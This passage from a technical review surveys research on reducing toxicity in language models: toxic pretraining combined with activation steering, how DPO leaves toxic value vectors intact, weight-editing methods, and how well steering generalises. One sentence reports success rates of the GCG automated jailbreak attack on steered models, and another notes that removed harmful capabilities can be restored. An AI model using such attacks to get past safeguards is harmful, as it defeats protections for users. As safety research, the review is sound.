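Prompting provides a simpler comparison because there is no steering strength to match. Li and colleagues put an instruction to be respectful and avoid toxic content before each prompt, and both models then had a loss of 2.62. On RealToxicityPrompts, the instruction hardly changed the clean model's score, from 31.15 to 31.00, but lowered the 10% model's from 46.08 to 24.84. On ToxiGen, the prompted clean model scored 32.12 and the prompted 10% model 29.07. The 10% model did better on both tests at the same loss, which is stronger evidence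 for the benefit of toxic pretraining than the main steering results on RealToxicityPrompts. However, Li and colleagues tested only one instruction, and another wording might have given a different result.

The researchers also applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO) to models with different amounts of toxic text:

| Toxic text | Fine-tuning: ToxiGen | Fine-tuning: RealToxicityPrompts | DPO: ToxiGen | DPO: RealToxicityPrompts |
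|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 38.86 | 29.67 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 33.91 | 19.85 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 27.45 | 13.02 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 26.88 | 13.19 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 29.34 | 15.97 |

Toxic pretraining made little difference after fine-tuning but a large one after DPO. The DPO model pretrained with 10% toxic text scored less than half as high on RealToxicityPrompts as the clean DPO model, with only slightly higher loss (2.73 compared with 2.71). This is the paper's best evidence that toxic pretraining can help on RealToxicityPrompts. The 10% DPO model also did better there than the 10% model with medium steering, which scored 14.28 at a loss of 2.85. On ToxiGen, steering was much more effective than DPO.

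DPO barely improved the clean model, however, lowering its score from 31.15 to 29.67. The developers of the Llama and Gemma models achieved much larger reductions with their own chat tuning. The preference data for DPO came from UltraFeedback, a general collection of ranked replies. Training specifically against toxic replies might give a clean model a low score too, leaving less for toxic pretraining to improve.

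Li and colleagues also claim that the 10% model with weak steering reduced toxicity more than all the alternatives and had the lowest loss. It had lower toxicity and lower loss than MEDA, INST, fine-tuning and DPO applied to clean models. But prompting the clean model gave a lower loss, and strong steering of the clean model gave a lower score on RealToxicityPrompts. The comparison with MEDA and INST may also be unfair, because those methods rely on labelled examples of toxic text and C4 contains few. A better test would be to label the 4chan posts in the 10% mixture and compare the result with unlabelled training on the same text.

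In a separate test, the researchers tried 200 harmful requests with GCG, an automated attack that searches for text that makes a model comply. Strong steering lowered the attack's success rate from 80% to 46% for the clean model and from 82% to 38.5% for the 10% model.

### Other evidence on toxic pretraining

Li and colleagues describe their results as a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic text, but that claim goes well beyond what experiments on models of this size can show. They found the effect in models with a billion parameters, trained on at most 26 billion tokens, and no published work appears to replicate the steering result in larger models. Larger models have more dimensions in which to keep features apart, and ordinary web text already contains some toxicity. Both factors could reduce the benefit of adding more toxic text.

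The choice of 4chan also makes it harder to tell what caused the effect. Its posts differ from C4 in style as well as toxicity, and the study had no model trained on harmless forum posts. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) included such a control in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*. They continued training an almost finished OLMo 1B on 4 billion tokens, about 5% of which came from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. Training normally on these documents made the model better at recognising toxic comments and more likely to write toxic text. Training only on their non-toxic sentences didn't improve recognition, so the improvement came from the toxic text, not just from forum style.

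Wang and colleagues then separated recognition from writing by changing the training loss. In the sentence "He called her an idiot, so the moderator removed his post", a model normally learns to predict every word, including the insult. Their method, Masked SLUNG, leaves the insult in the text but gives the model no reward for predicting it. The model still has to use the insult to predict what follows:

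loss = −Σ over non-toxic tokens of log p(token | all earlier tokens)

Models trained this way recognised toxicity better than those trained normally on the same documents, without writing more toxic text than before. The advantage remained after instruction tuning. This weakens the case for adding toxic text in the ordinary way, since a model can apparently learn to recognise toxicity without learning to produce it. Wang and colleagues didn't steer their models, so it's unclear whether masked training would make steering more effective.

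The difference matters most for open models, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without steering. Without steering, the 10% model scored almost 50% higher than the clean one on RealToxicityPrompts. A clearer toxicity direction might also make it easier to steer the model towards abuse, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

More recent work has rewritten harmful text instead of adding it unchanged. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, over 20 times as much text as the Olmo-1B models were trained on. They rewrote harmful passages to explain the dangers, turned the worst ones into requests followed by refusals, and in some versions inserted a special marker into harmful text. They introduced this material at the start of pretraining, 20%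 or 60% of the way through, or not at all.

With ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text was the most likely to complete harmful requests. This agrees with the argument that removing all harmful material can backfire. But the safe-only model also saw no examples of refusals during pretraining, which may be the main reason it did worse. The study measured compliance with harmful requests, not toxic continuations.

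Sam and colleagues also found some evidence that models are easier to control when they represent harmful text clearly. Probes separated safe from harmful text most accurately in models trained on the marked text from the start. These models were also the safest under a decoding method that discards candidate continuations likely to be followed by the harmful-text marker. However, this method uses the model's token probabilities and doesn't change its activations, so the result doesn't show that a steering vector would work better.

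The text a model sees at the end of pretraining can also change the effect of later training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), models that saw a safety-related collection in their last 500 million tokens of pretraining kept more of their refusals than models that saw ordinary web text. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the measure of lost refusals was 7.2 with the safety collection and 11.8 with web text. A single pass through the safety collection, or 219 million tokens, gave most of the benefit.

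## Studies of what changes inside a detoxified model

A model's toxicity score can fall because the model can no longer write abuse, or because it still can but does so less often. To tell these apart, researchers have compared models' weights and activations before and after detoxification. In the best-known study, preference training made GPT-2 much less toxic but left the parts that promote toxic words almost unchanged. A later study found equally small weight changes in models with up to 8 billion parameters, but explained differently how those changes lower toxicity.

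### Toxic value vectors in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 Medium, a base model with 24 layers. They concentrated on the feed-forward layers, whose output is a sum over neurons:

FFN(x) = Σ_i m_i·v_i, where m_i = φ(k_i·x)

Here x is the residual stream vector that reaches the layer, and i runs over the layer's 4,096 neurons. The key vector k_i determines which inputs activate neuron i, and the neuron adds the value vector v_i to the residual stream when it is active. The function φ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into negative numbers close to zero.

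To find neurons involved in toxicity, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on the model's last-layer activations for comments from a Jigsaw dataset. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly. They then picked the 128 of the model's 98,304 value vectors that were closest in direction to the probe.

Adding a value vector v with activation m to GPT-2's final residual stream multiplies the unnormalized probability of token w by exp(m·(e_w·v)), where e_w is the vector that GPT-2 uses to score w. With an activation of 2 and a dot product of 0.5, the token becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to a token that v doesn't affect. Ranking all tokens by e_w·v therefore shows which words a value vector promotes. One toxic vector promoted swear words, another "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and a third sexual terms. Even a small model seems to have separate components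 for several kinds of toxic text.

These vectors also affect what the model writes. Lee and colleagues subtracted one vector at a time from the last layer's activations while GPT-2 continued 1,199 especially challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They chose the steering strengths so that perplexity roughly matched that of a version of GPT-2 trained with DPO:

| Intervention | Toxicity | Perplexity |
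|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Subtracting one toxic value vector | 0.305 | 23.3 |
| Subtracting the probe's direction | 0.245 | 23.6 |
| DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |

Few studies compare steering with preference training at nearly equal perplexity. In this comparison, DPO reduced toxicity more, but subtracting a single direction achieved over four-fifths of that reduction.

### What DPO changed in GPT-2

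For the DPO training, Lee and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences as prompts. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's own, and the rejected one was a toxic continuation they generated with PPLM. The training targeted toxicity alone, which makes its effects easier to trace than those of a developer's full chat tuning.

Toxicity fell by more than half, but the weights hardly changed. Every set of weights, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version (1 means an identical direction). However, the toxic vectors' average activations dropped on the same prompts.

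This happens because training slightly shifts the residual stream that reaches these neurons. Suppose a toxic neuron has key vector (2, 1) and value vector v, and the residual stream is (1, 1). The dot product of the key vector and the residual stream is 3, so the neuron adds about 3·v. If training shifts the residual stream to (−0.5, 0.8), the dot product is −0.2, and the neuron adds only about −0.08·v. The key and value vectors are unchanged, but the neuron now gives toxic words almost no support.

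The shift comes from many tiny changes in earlier layers. Most neurons there are inactive on a given prompt, which in GPT-2 means their activations are slightly negative rather than zero. Suppose 1,000 such neurons each have an activation of −0.05, and training moves each of their value vectors by −0.01 along some direction. Each neuron then adds 0.0005 along that direction, and together they add 0.5. In line with this, Lee and colleagues found that most value vectors in the layers just before a toxic neuron had moved in the opposite direction to the residual stream's shift. They suspect that DPO spreads small changes across many neurons because it penalises the model for drifting from the reference model.

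Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the model's capacity to produce toxic text without removing it. They restored the tuned model's toxic output to about its original level, which is much stronger evidence for this than the similarity of the weights before and after tuning. Similar weights are weak evidence on their own, since DPO's effect shows that a small change in weights can change a model's output substantially.

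### Whether the account holds in larger models

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Medium and three larger base models. They trained each model with DPO on the same kind of toxic and non-toxic pairs. In all four, the value vectors after training had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with those before training, so this part of the GPT-2 result holds in the larger models.

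The toxic neurons account for much less of DPO's effect than the GPT-2 study suggested. To isolate their contribution, Yang and colleagues took each original model and set the activations of its 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. This reproduced 24% of DPO's toxicity reduction in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral-7B, and about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

The rest of the reduction came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. A neuron's contribution to toxicity is its activation multiplied by the alignment of its value vector with the toxicity probe. If the alignment is 0.5 and the activation falls from 2 to 1.9, the contribution falls from 1 to 0.95. If the alignment is −0.5 and the activation rises from 2 to 2.1, the contribution falls from −1 to −1.05. Both changes make toxic text slightly less likely, even if neither neuron is obviously related to swearing.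 After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less to toxicity, and the others contributed more.

Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups, by whether they pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activation had been positive or negative. They then gave all four groups their post-DPO activations:

| Model | Original | Toxic neurons changed | Four groups changed | DPO |
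|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |

The four groups account for most or all of DPO's effect, partly because the researchers included only neurons that had moved away from toxicity. The grouping also depends on treating toxicity as a single direction. When the researchers used three directions for GPT-2, many neurons moved away from toxicity along one and towards it along another.

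Yang and colleagues also tested a form of steering that doesn't require knowing the result of DPO. They changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction the probe indicated would lower toxicity. Toxicity fell to 0.241 in Llama-3.1-8B, the same as with DPO, and fell below DPO's level in the other three models. Perplexity was also lower than with DPO. However, the models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped less with the real text, a decline that the perplexity scores did not reflect. For Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap score fell from 0.225 to 0.196 with steering, compared with 0.221 for DPO.

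Preference training and steering may be more alike inside the model than they appear, because both can lower toxicity by shifting activations while leaving the toxic value vectors in place. The main difference is that DPO produces the shift by changing the weights.

Some evidence also suggests that DPO acts on a fairly general representation of toxicity. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained multilingual models on the English pairs from the GPT-2 study and tested them in 17 languages. For mGPT, a base model with 1.3 billion parameters, the toxicity probability fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. Its toxic value vectors promoted toxic words in several languages, and prompts in different languages activated the same neurons, which became less active after DPO. The toxicity probability of Llama 3 8B also fell, from 64.2% to 20.1%,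 but the neuron analysis covered only mGPT.

All of these models were base models that researchers trained with DPO for the experiment. Developers usually put their chat-tuned models through several kinds of training on far more varied data, and none of these studies traced how that training lowers toxicity. Developers also use supervised fine-tuning, which normally doesn't penalize drift from a reference model, so it might spread its changes less evenly across the weights.

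### Editing toxicity out of the weights

If preference training leaves the capacity for toxic text in place, one response is to remove it from the weights directly. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, do this with a method called ProFS:

1. Run pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences through the model and subtract their activations at each layer.
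2. Remove the part of each difference that lies along the average non-toxic activation, which mostly represents common words and punctuation.
3. Find the few directions that account for most of the remaining differences, and treat them as the toxic subspace.
4. Change the feed-forward weights so that the layer can't write anything in that subspace.

For a single toxic direction u of length 1, the last step replaces each value vector v with v − (v·u)·u. If u is (0.6, 0.8) and a value vector is (5, 0), their dot product is 3, and the edited vector is (5, 0) − (1.8, 2.4) = (3.2, −2.4). The edited vector is perpendicular to u, so the neuron adds nothing along u however active it is.

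Removing the same component from the layer's output at runtime would have exactly the same effect, so editing differs from steering in where the change is stored. Editing produces new weights that people can copy and reuse, as *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) points out, while steering has to run every time the model does.

With 500 pairs, ProFS lowered GPT-2 Medium's toxicity score from 48.0 to 26.8 on a scale of 0 to 100, while DPO with 2,000 pairs lowered it to 36.4. Perplexity rose from 29.7 to 32.5 with ProFS and hardly changed with DPO, so part of ProFS's advantage may come from a stronger intervention. An earlier steering method that acts on attention heads lowered toxicity to 27.9. Skipping ProFS's second step lowered toxicity to 9.9, but perplexity rose to 95 and the model wrote nonsense.

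ProFS works almost as well when half the pairs have their toxic and non-toxic labels swapped. Swapping a pair's labels only reverses the sign of the difference between its two texts, and ProFS removes the whole line along which they differ. It therefore also removes whatever the model would have written in the non-toxic direction.

Switching off individual neurons is much less effective. *Projecting Out the Malice*, which proposes a related method called GloSS, reports that switching off the 500 most toxic value vectors lowered toxicity by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B-Base. One reason is that a value vector promotes the opposite set of words when its activation is negative. Some vectors that look harmless promote swear words this way, so the remaining neurons can still produce toxic text.

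GloSS collects candidate directions from every layer, keeps those that most strongly promote words from a list of bad words, and removes the subspace they span from every feed-forward layer it edits. Toxicity fell from 0.427 to 0.245 in Llama3.1-8B and from 0.469 to 0.214 in Qwen3-14B-base. Removing random subspaces of the same size left toxicity almost unchanged, which is good evidence that the chosen directions matter. But about half of the measured toxicity remained. The attention heads can still write to the removed subspace, and a list of bad words is poorly suited to finding directions that promote politely worded hostility.

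Choosing which layers to edit is also hard. Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, compared how five small models, most of them chat-tuned, respond to toxic and neutral text. The layers that differed most were early ones in TinyLlama and late ones in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Editing the feed-forward layers lowered the share of unsafe replies by about 6 percentage points in both models, while editing only the attention layers raised it by about 4. Their method finds layers that respond differently to toxic input, which may not be the layers that produce toxic output.

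*Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (2024) compares editing selected weights with supervised fine-tuning and DPO in Mistral-7B. Fine-tuning and DPO left the toxicity of those weights almost unchanged and shifted activations away from them, whereas editing made the weights less toxic. The paper presents this mechanism as a hypothesis, which agrees with the GPT-2 study, but probing some weights can't establish that an edited model has no other way to produce toxic text.

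### Reading toxicity from steered activations

Steering doesn't change the weights of a base or chat-tuned model, so researchers don't need to check whether the weights have kept the capacity for toxic text. They can usefully ask whether the model still represents toxicity while the steering is on.

Adding a fixed vector shifts the activations of toxic and non-toxic texts equally, so the difference between them remains at the steered layer. A linear probe trained before steering may then classify every text as harmless, because all its scores shift by the same amount. A new probe with a different offset undoes the shift exactly and is as accurate as the old one was before steering.

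Methods that move different activations by different amounts can hide more information from probes than methods that move them all equally. Removing a whole direction, for example, defeats any probe that relies on that direction alone. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) note in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that such linear methods protect only against linear probes, and that a more flexible probe can readily recover the information.

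Simai and colleagues' own method trains one network to turn an activation into a code that contains as little information as possible about a concept, such as gender. A second network rebuilds the activation from that code and a stated value of the concept, so changing the value steers the activation. If an ideal version rebuilt every activation with the value "non-toxic", even a flexible probe couldn't tell which texts had been toxic. But Simai and colleagues note that training isn't guaranteed to reach the ideal conditions.

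Steering may also produce activations that differ from those a harmless text would produce. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), linear probes could distinguish steered from unsteered activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and their accuracy rose with steering strength.

No published study appears to have trained new toxicity probes at every layer after the steered layer and compared a base model with its chat-tuned version. Such a test would show whether steering changes how later layers represent toxic text or only which words the model is likely to produce.

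### Whether later layers undo the steering

Later layers can cancel a steering vector added at one layer. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered a model towards happiness at a single layer and found no change in its behaviour. Probes detected the shift towards happiness at the steered layer, but it disappeared within a few layers. Steering a range of layers made the effect last until the output.

This resembles self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate for a removed part. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that some neurons in the last feed-forward layer partly compensate for the loss of an attention head. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the opposing components are already at work in the untouched model, rather than responding to damage. If so, a steering vector may fade because later layers normally counteract large values along its direction.

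Larger models sometimes correct themselves in the text they generate. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used sparse-autoencoder features to steer models off topic. In 3.8% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B interrupted itself with a remark such as "wait, that's not right" and started again while the steering was still active. Smaller models did so less often. Switching off 26 features linked to this behaviour reduced repeated attempts by 25%.

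Later layers evidently don't fully cancel the effect of steering against toxicity, since steering makes the output less toxic in many experiments. The GPT-2 study avoided cancellation by subtracting its vectors at the last layer. Cancellation might help explain why steering several layers often works better than steering one, and why Braun and colleagues found it hard to steer summaries towards toxicity. But nobody seems to have followed a toxicity vector through the layers of a base model and its chat-tuned version to see whether chat tuning strengthens the cancellation.

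### Retained capacity and disposition

Yang and colleagues describe the harmful capabilities of a DPO-trained model as "thinly masked", because small disruptions anywhere in the network might bring them back. This warning about robustness is reasonable and fits the finding that ordinary fine-tuning can undo much of the effect of chat tuning. Chat-tuned models also keep some capacity for toxic text. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), four chat-tuned Llama and Qwen models had toxic ratios of 34% to 40% when stress-tested with ToxiGen prompts.

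DPO leaves GPT-2's toxic value vectors intact, so some inputs or changes to the model could still activate them. The intact vectors do not show that the model has a hidden wish to be toxic, since GPT-2 had the same vectors before DPO and what it wrote then depended on the prompt. Evidence of such a wish would have to be something like a model steering harmless conversations towards abuse whenever it could.

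If DPO makes toxic text less likely across a wide range of ordinary prompts, it has changed the model's disposition, even if every toxic vector is still there and the model retains the capacity to produce such text. The same is true of steering for as long as it is on. The size of the change depends on how many circumstances would still lead to toxic text, which can't be determined by inspecting the weights.

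A model also needs some representation of toxicity to recognise abuse and decline to join in. One baseline in *Projecting Out the Malice* relies on this representation when it has the model check its own output for harm. This baseline lowered the toxicity of Qwen3-8B-base from 0.452 to 0.243, slightly more than removing the toxic subspace did, with almost no change in perplexity. An edit that erased the model's entire representation of toxicity could make such checks impossible. The main tests of ProFS and GloSS measured fluency and general ability, but not whether the edited models could still recognise toxic text.

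Even a very accurate toxicity probe may mainly detect the presence of certain words. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced one probe's confidence largely to a small set of features that respond to specific words in the early layers and persist through the later ones. Such a probe would give a high score to an insult, a complaint about the insult, and a moderator's decision to remove it. To learn about a model's disposition, researchers would have to measure how often its toxic neurons activate while it writes its own replies, across the range of conversations it is likely to have.

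## Tests of whether lower toxicity holds beyond the benchmark

A developer who steers a model away from toxic text needs the effect to hold for prompts, tasks and users that the benchmark didn't include. Researchers have tested steering vectors outside the conditions they were made for, but mostly with other traits, such as sycophancy or a formal writing style. Only one of the steering studies described below, *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), measured how toxic the steered models' own writing was. The others provide only indirect evidence about toxicity, which may be easier or harder to steer than the traits they covered.

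### Prompts that respond the wrong way

Tan and colleagues found that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions in some datasets. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line to the propensity scores for each question, and called its slope the steerability. For example, if one question has propensities of −1, 0 and 2 at strengths of −1, 0 and 1, its slope is 1.5. If another has propensities of 1, 0.5 and −0.5 at the same strengths, its slope is −0.75. The average slope is about 0.4, so the vector seems to work even though it has the opposite effect on the second question.

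The format of the questions explained part of the variation in how well steering worked. Although the researchers had balanced the training questions so that answers A and B showed the trait equally often, in many datasets the vector still worked much better when the answer that showed the trait had one particular letter.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, ran a similar test on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 36 datasets. Steering shifted the model in the wrong direction on about a third of all questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% by dataset. These figures include very small shifts, many of which wouldn't change the model's answer.

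They also made the vectors from seven kinds of prompt, some of which added an instruction or five worked examples. No kind was clearly best, but some vectors made from the same questions with different prompts were almost at right angles, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07. If such different directions can steer about equally well, a vector that lowers toxicity need not be the direction in which the model represents toxicity.

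Toxicity studies rarely report the share of prompts that steering makes worse, partly because it is hard to measure. If 4% of a model's continuations are toxic, 25 continuations of a prompt contain one toxic text on average. A change from one to zero or two could easily be chance. Researchers could instead write a toxic and a polite continuation for each prompt and measure how steering changes the difference between their log-probabilities. This would also work for chat-tuned models that almost never write the toxic version.

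### What predicts reliable steering

Braun and colleagues found two geometric properties of the training examples that predict how well a steering vector works. One is directional agreement, the cosine similarity between the steering vector and the difference within each training pair. If two pairs have differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1), the steering vector is their average, (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. If the differences are (3, 1) and (−2, 1), the average is (0.5, 1), which is at right angles to the second difference, so moving along it does not bring the second pair's negative example closer to its positive one.

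The other property is how well the vector separates positive from negative examples. A standard measure of this is

d′ = (m₊ − m₋)/s

where m₊ and m₋ are the two groups' average positions along the vector and s is their spread. With averages 2 apart and a spread of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. With a spread of 2, d′ is 1, and if the groups follow bell curves, about 31% of each lies on the wrong side of the midpoint. Datasets with higher agreement and better separation had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

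Toxicity probably has high separation, since a linear probe could accurately tell toxic comments from harmless ones in GPT-2 Medium. Its agreement may be lower. CHaRS, which gives each cluster of toxic activations its own shift, outperformed a single map, suggesting that toxic texts don't all differ from harmless ones in the same direction. If so, a fixed vector should lower average toxicity but fail on some kinds of abuse. Researchers could easily check this by calculating separation and agreement for each kind.

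### New instructions and new tasks

Tan and colleagues also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged a trait, in the system prompt or the user's message, and applied vectors made without those instructions. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually worked on the changed ones too, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but steering was weaker on average under the new instructions.

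Vectors transferred somewhat better between settings in which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. The correlation was weak, but if it holds for toxicity, a vector made from ordinary comments would tend to work less well when a user demands abuse or a system prompt tells the model to play a bigot, which is when developers need it most. No published study appears to have steered a model against toxicity while it played an assigned persona, so these results are the closest available evidence.

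A change of task can weaken steering more than a change of instructions. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) made vectors for 36 writing styles in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They had each model answer general questions with and without a style, averaged the difference in activations, and chose the layer and strength that best expressed the style while keeping the text coherent. They then used the vectors on 125 summaries and 100 emails.

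Many styles became much weaker in the new tasks, especially in summaries, though a few became stronger. Second-person narration and headed sections transferred poorly in both models, while the tweet style became stronger. Part of the change may come from the scoring, because one language-model judge rated the original answers from 0 to 100 and another rated the summaries and emails from −2 to 2. Even so, it is risky to assume that a vector tuned on one task will have the same effect on another.

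The style closest to toxicity was "sharply critical", defined as using critical and hostile language. The researchers added this style but never tried to remove hostility. Their results do suggest another explanation for why summaries were hard to make toxic in *Beyond Multiple Choice*. Summaries may be hard to steer towards many styles, including harmless ones, so the difficulty needn't come from safety training.

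A developer may also want to steer for several traits at once, such as lower toxicity and greater formality. When Subbiah and colleagues combined two vectors, the average expression of each style fell by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and the method. With four vectors, most methods left the requested styles weak or absent.

Some of this loss occurs because averaging more vectors dilutes each one. The method that best preserved coherence scales each vector to a length of 1, averages them and multiplies the result by a fixed strength. Each vector therefore has half as much weight in an average of four as in an average of two. Raising the strength could compensate, but it might reduce coherence, and the researchers would have to retune it for each number of vectors.

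### Side effects on other behaviours

Most toxicity studies check for side effects with perplexity and MMLU. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, looked much more widely. They applied five steering methods to chat-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and measured the results on 17 datasets. They steered the models to answer harmful requests, to make fewer factual errors or to show less bias, and summarised the unintended changes as

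entanglement = √[(1/n)·Σ_d (s_d − u_d)²]

Here n is the number of datasets that don't test the target behaviour, and s_d and u_d are the model's scores on dataset d with and without steering. Squaring gives large changes extra weight. Three changes of 2 points each give an entanglement of 2, while one change of 6 points and two of zero give about 3.5. Improvements count as much as deterioration, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that steering did harm.

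The largest changes were in social behaviours, such as uncritical agreement with the user, and in moral and political judgments, while average changes on reasoning tests stayed below 2%. A toxicity study that checks only MMLU could therefore miss the most likely side effects. For instance, a vector towards kindness might make a model agree with whatever its user says, and neither MMLU nor perplexity would reveal it.

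*SteeringSafety* uses ToxiGen, but only to ask models whether they agree with toxic statements. Steering reduced bias by less than 20%, probably in part because the models showed little bias before steering. CAA had a negative ratio of effectiveness to entanglement for bias on Gemma and Qwen. Entanglement can't be negative under the paper's formula, so CAA must have made these models more biased on average. Siu and colleagues instead interpret a negative ratio as more side effects than benefit.

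Steering models to answer harmful requests made Llama do much worse on the ToxiGen questions but hardly changed Qwen's score. Complying with harmful requests and agreeing with hateful statements are evidently partly separate behaviors. This fits the earlier finding that an "uncensored" version of Gemma-2-2B still wrote very little toxic text.

Siu and colleagues could limit side effects by steering the model only when a prompt resembled the target behaviour. This worked well for harmful requests, which look different from ordinary ones, but poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the threshold for steering. Toxicity may have the same problem, since many RealToxicityPrompts openings that lead to abuse look harmless. Methods that check each token as the model writes, such as CLABS, can react once the text has turned hostile.

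### Long conversations

A standard continuation test stops after about 20 tokens, whereas a conversation with an assistant may run to thousands. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts over 20 turns and measured the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept:

| Method | First reply | After 20 turns |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | 36% | 10% |
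| Linear-AcT | 52% | 37% |
| System prompt | 91% | 71% |
| The paper's own method | 93% | 80% |

CAA failed because the model fell into repetitive loops. To save time, a language model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens and reuses them at each step. Steering alters these results, and the altered ones accumulate as the conversation grows, so attention heads use more and more of them. The researchers had chosen each method's settings using only the first reply, as a developer might when tuning a toxicity vector. *DIAL* (2026), which steers with a small trained network instead of a fixed vector, also found weaker effects later in a ten-turn conversation than on the same requests asked separately.

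The same failure would look like success in a toxicity test. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* has a better design, though it tests honesty and compassion rather than toxicity. One copy of a model plays the assistant, with a malicious system prompt and steering to counteract it. An unsteered copy plays the user for five or ten turns. The study measures how often the assistant reuses sentences and phrases, and compares this with an unsteered assistant, since some repetition is normal in a long conversation. A toxicity version could have the simulated user insult the assistant and try to provoke it.

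### Other languages and dialects

The evidence on other languages comes from training rather than steering. Li and colleagues trained multilingual models with DPO on English examples and found lower toxicity across 17 languages. mGPT improved least in Hindi, Korean and Czech, perhaps because it represents these languages less like English. A model's accuracy at matching sentences with their translations strongly predicted how well the training transferred. *Breaking mBad! Supervised Fine-tuning for Cross-Lingual Detoxification* (2025) also reports better transfer between languages that the model represents similarly.

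By contrast, *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) calls the transfer of safety between languages unreliable, especially to languages with little training data. The two conclusions are compatible. Li and colleagues chose their 17 languages because Perspective could score them, which leaves out most of the world's smaller languages.

An English toxicity vector would plausibly follow the same pattern, since toxic prompts in several languages activated the same neurons in mGPT. But nobody seems to have published a test of a toxicity vector made in one language and used in another.

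*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found that older detoxification methods, including PPLM, a forerunner of steering, made models much worse at continuing text in African-American English, though the models stayed fairly fluent in White-aligned English. The detoxified models also avoided words such as "gay" and "Muslim", and stronger detoxification made both problems worse. A steering vector made from similarly biased examples could have the same effects, so researchers should measure perplexity separately for each dialect at the steering strength they recommend.

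### Hostility without swear words

Steered models seem to avoid more than swear words. Banning a list of swear words and slurs only slightly lowered GPT-2's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts, whereas steering with DeStein brought GPT2-large's close to zero. Avoiding those words alone is unlikely to explain so large a drop, but changing the subject or making hostility less obvious could.

*IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses a RoBERTa classifier trained on ToxiGen to detect less obvious hostility. When the base model Pythia-1B continued prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, its expected maximum toxicity was 0.548. A word filter lowered this by 18%, DPO by 27%, a decoding method by 48%, and the paper's own training method by 55%. The methods evidently differ in how much they reduce toxicity that doesn't depend on particular words. But the classifier probably also flags open abuse, so the figures don't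 isolate implicit toxicity. The comparison also didn't include steering.

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on steering. Their method, *CausalDetox*, resembles ITI but chooses attention heads differently. For each head, they estimate the probability that a text would be toxic if some feature of the head's output were present and non-toxic if it were absent. They calculate this from recorded activations and correct for shared factors such as topic, so the method's causal claims depend on statistical assumptions.

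They tested four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of sentences: paraphrases of ToxiGen statements, paraphrases from a collection called Implicit Hate, and openly rude sentences from *ParaDetox*. They say that they used instruction-tuned versions by default, although they also call the unsteered models "pre-trained". Detoxify scored the output:

| Model | ToxiGen | Implicit Hate | *ParaDetox* |
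|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.250 → 0.183 | 0.299 → 0.214 | 0.475 → 0.364 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.178 → 0.139 | 0.228 → 0.155 | 0.387 → 0.348 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.159 → 0.121 | 0.236 → 0.194 | 0.310 → 0.248 |
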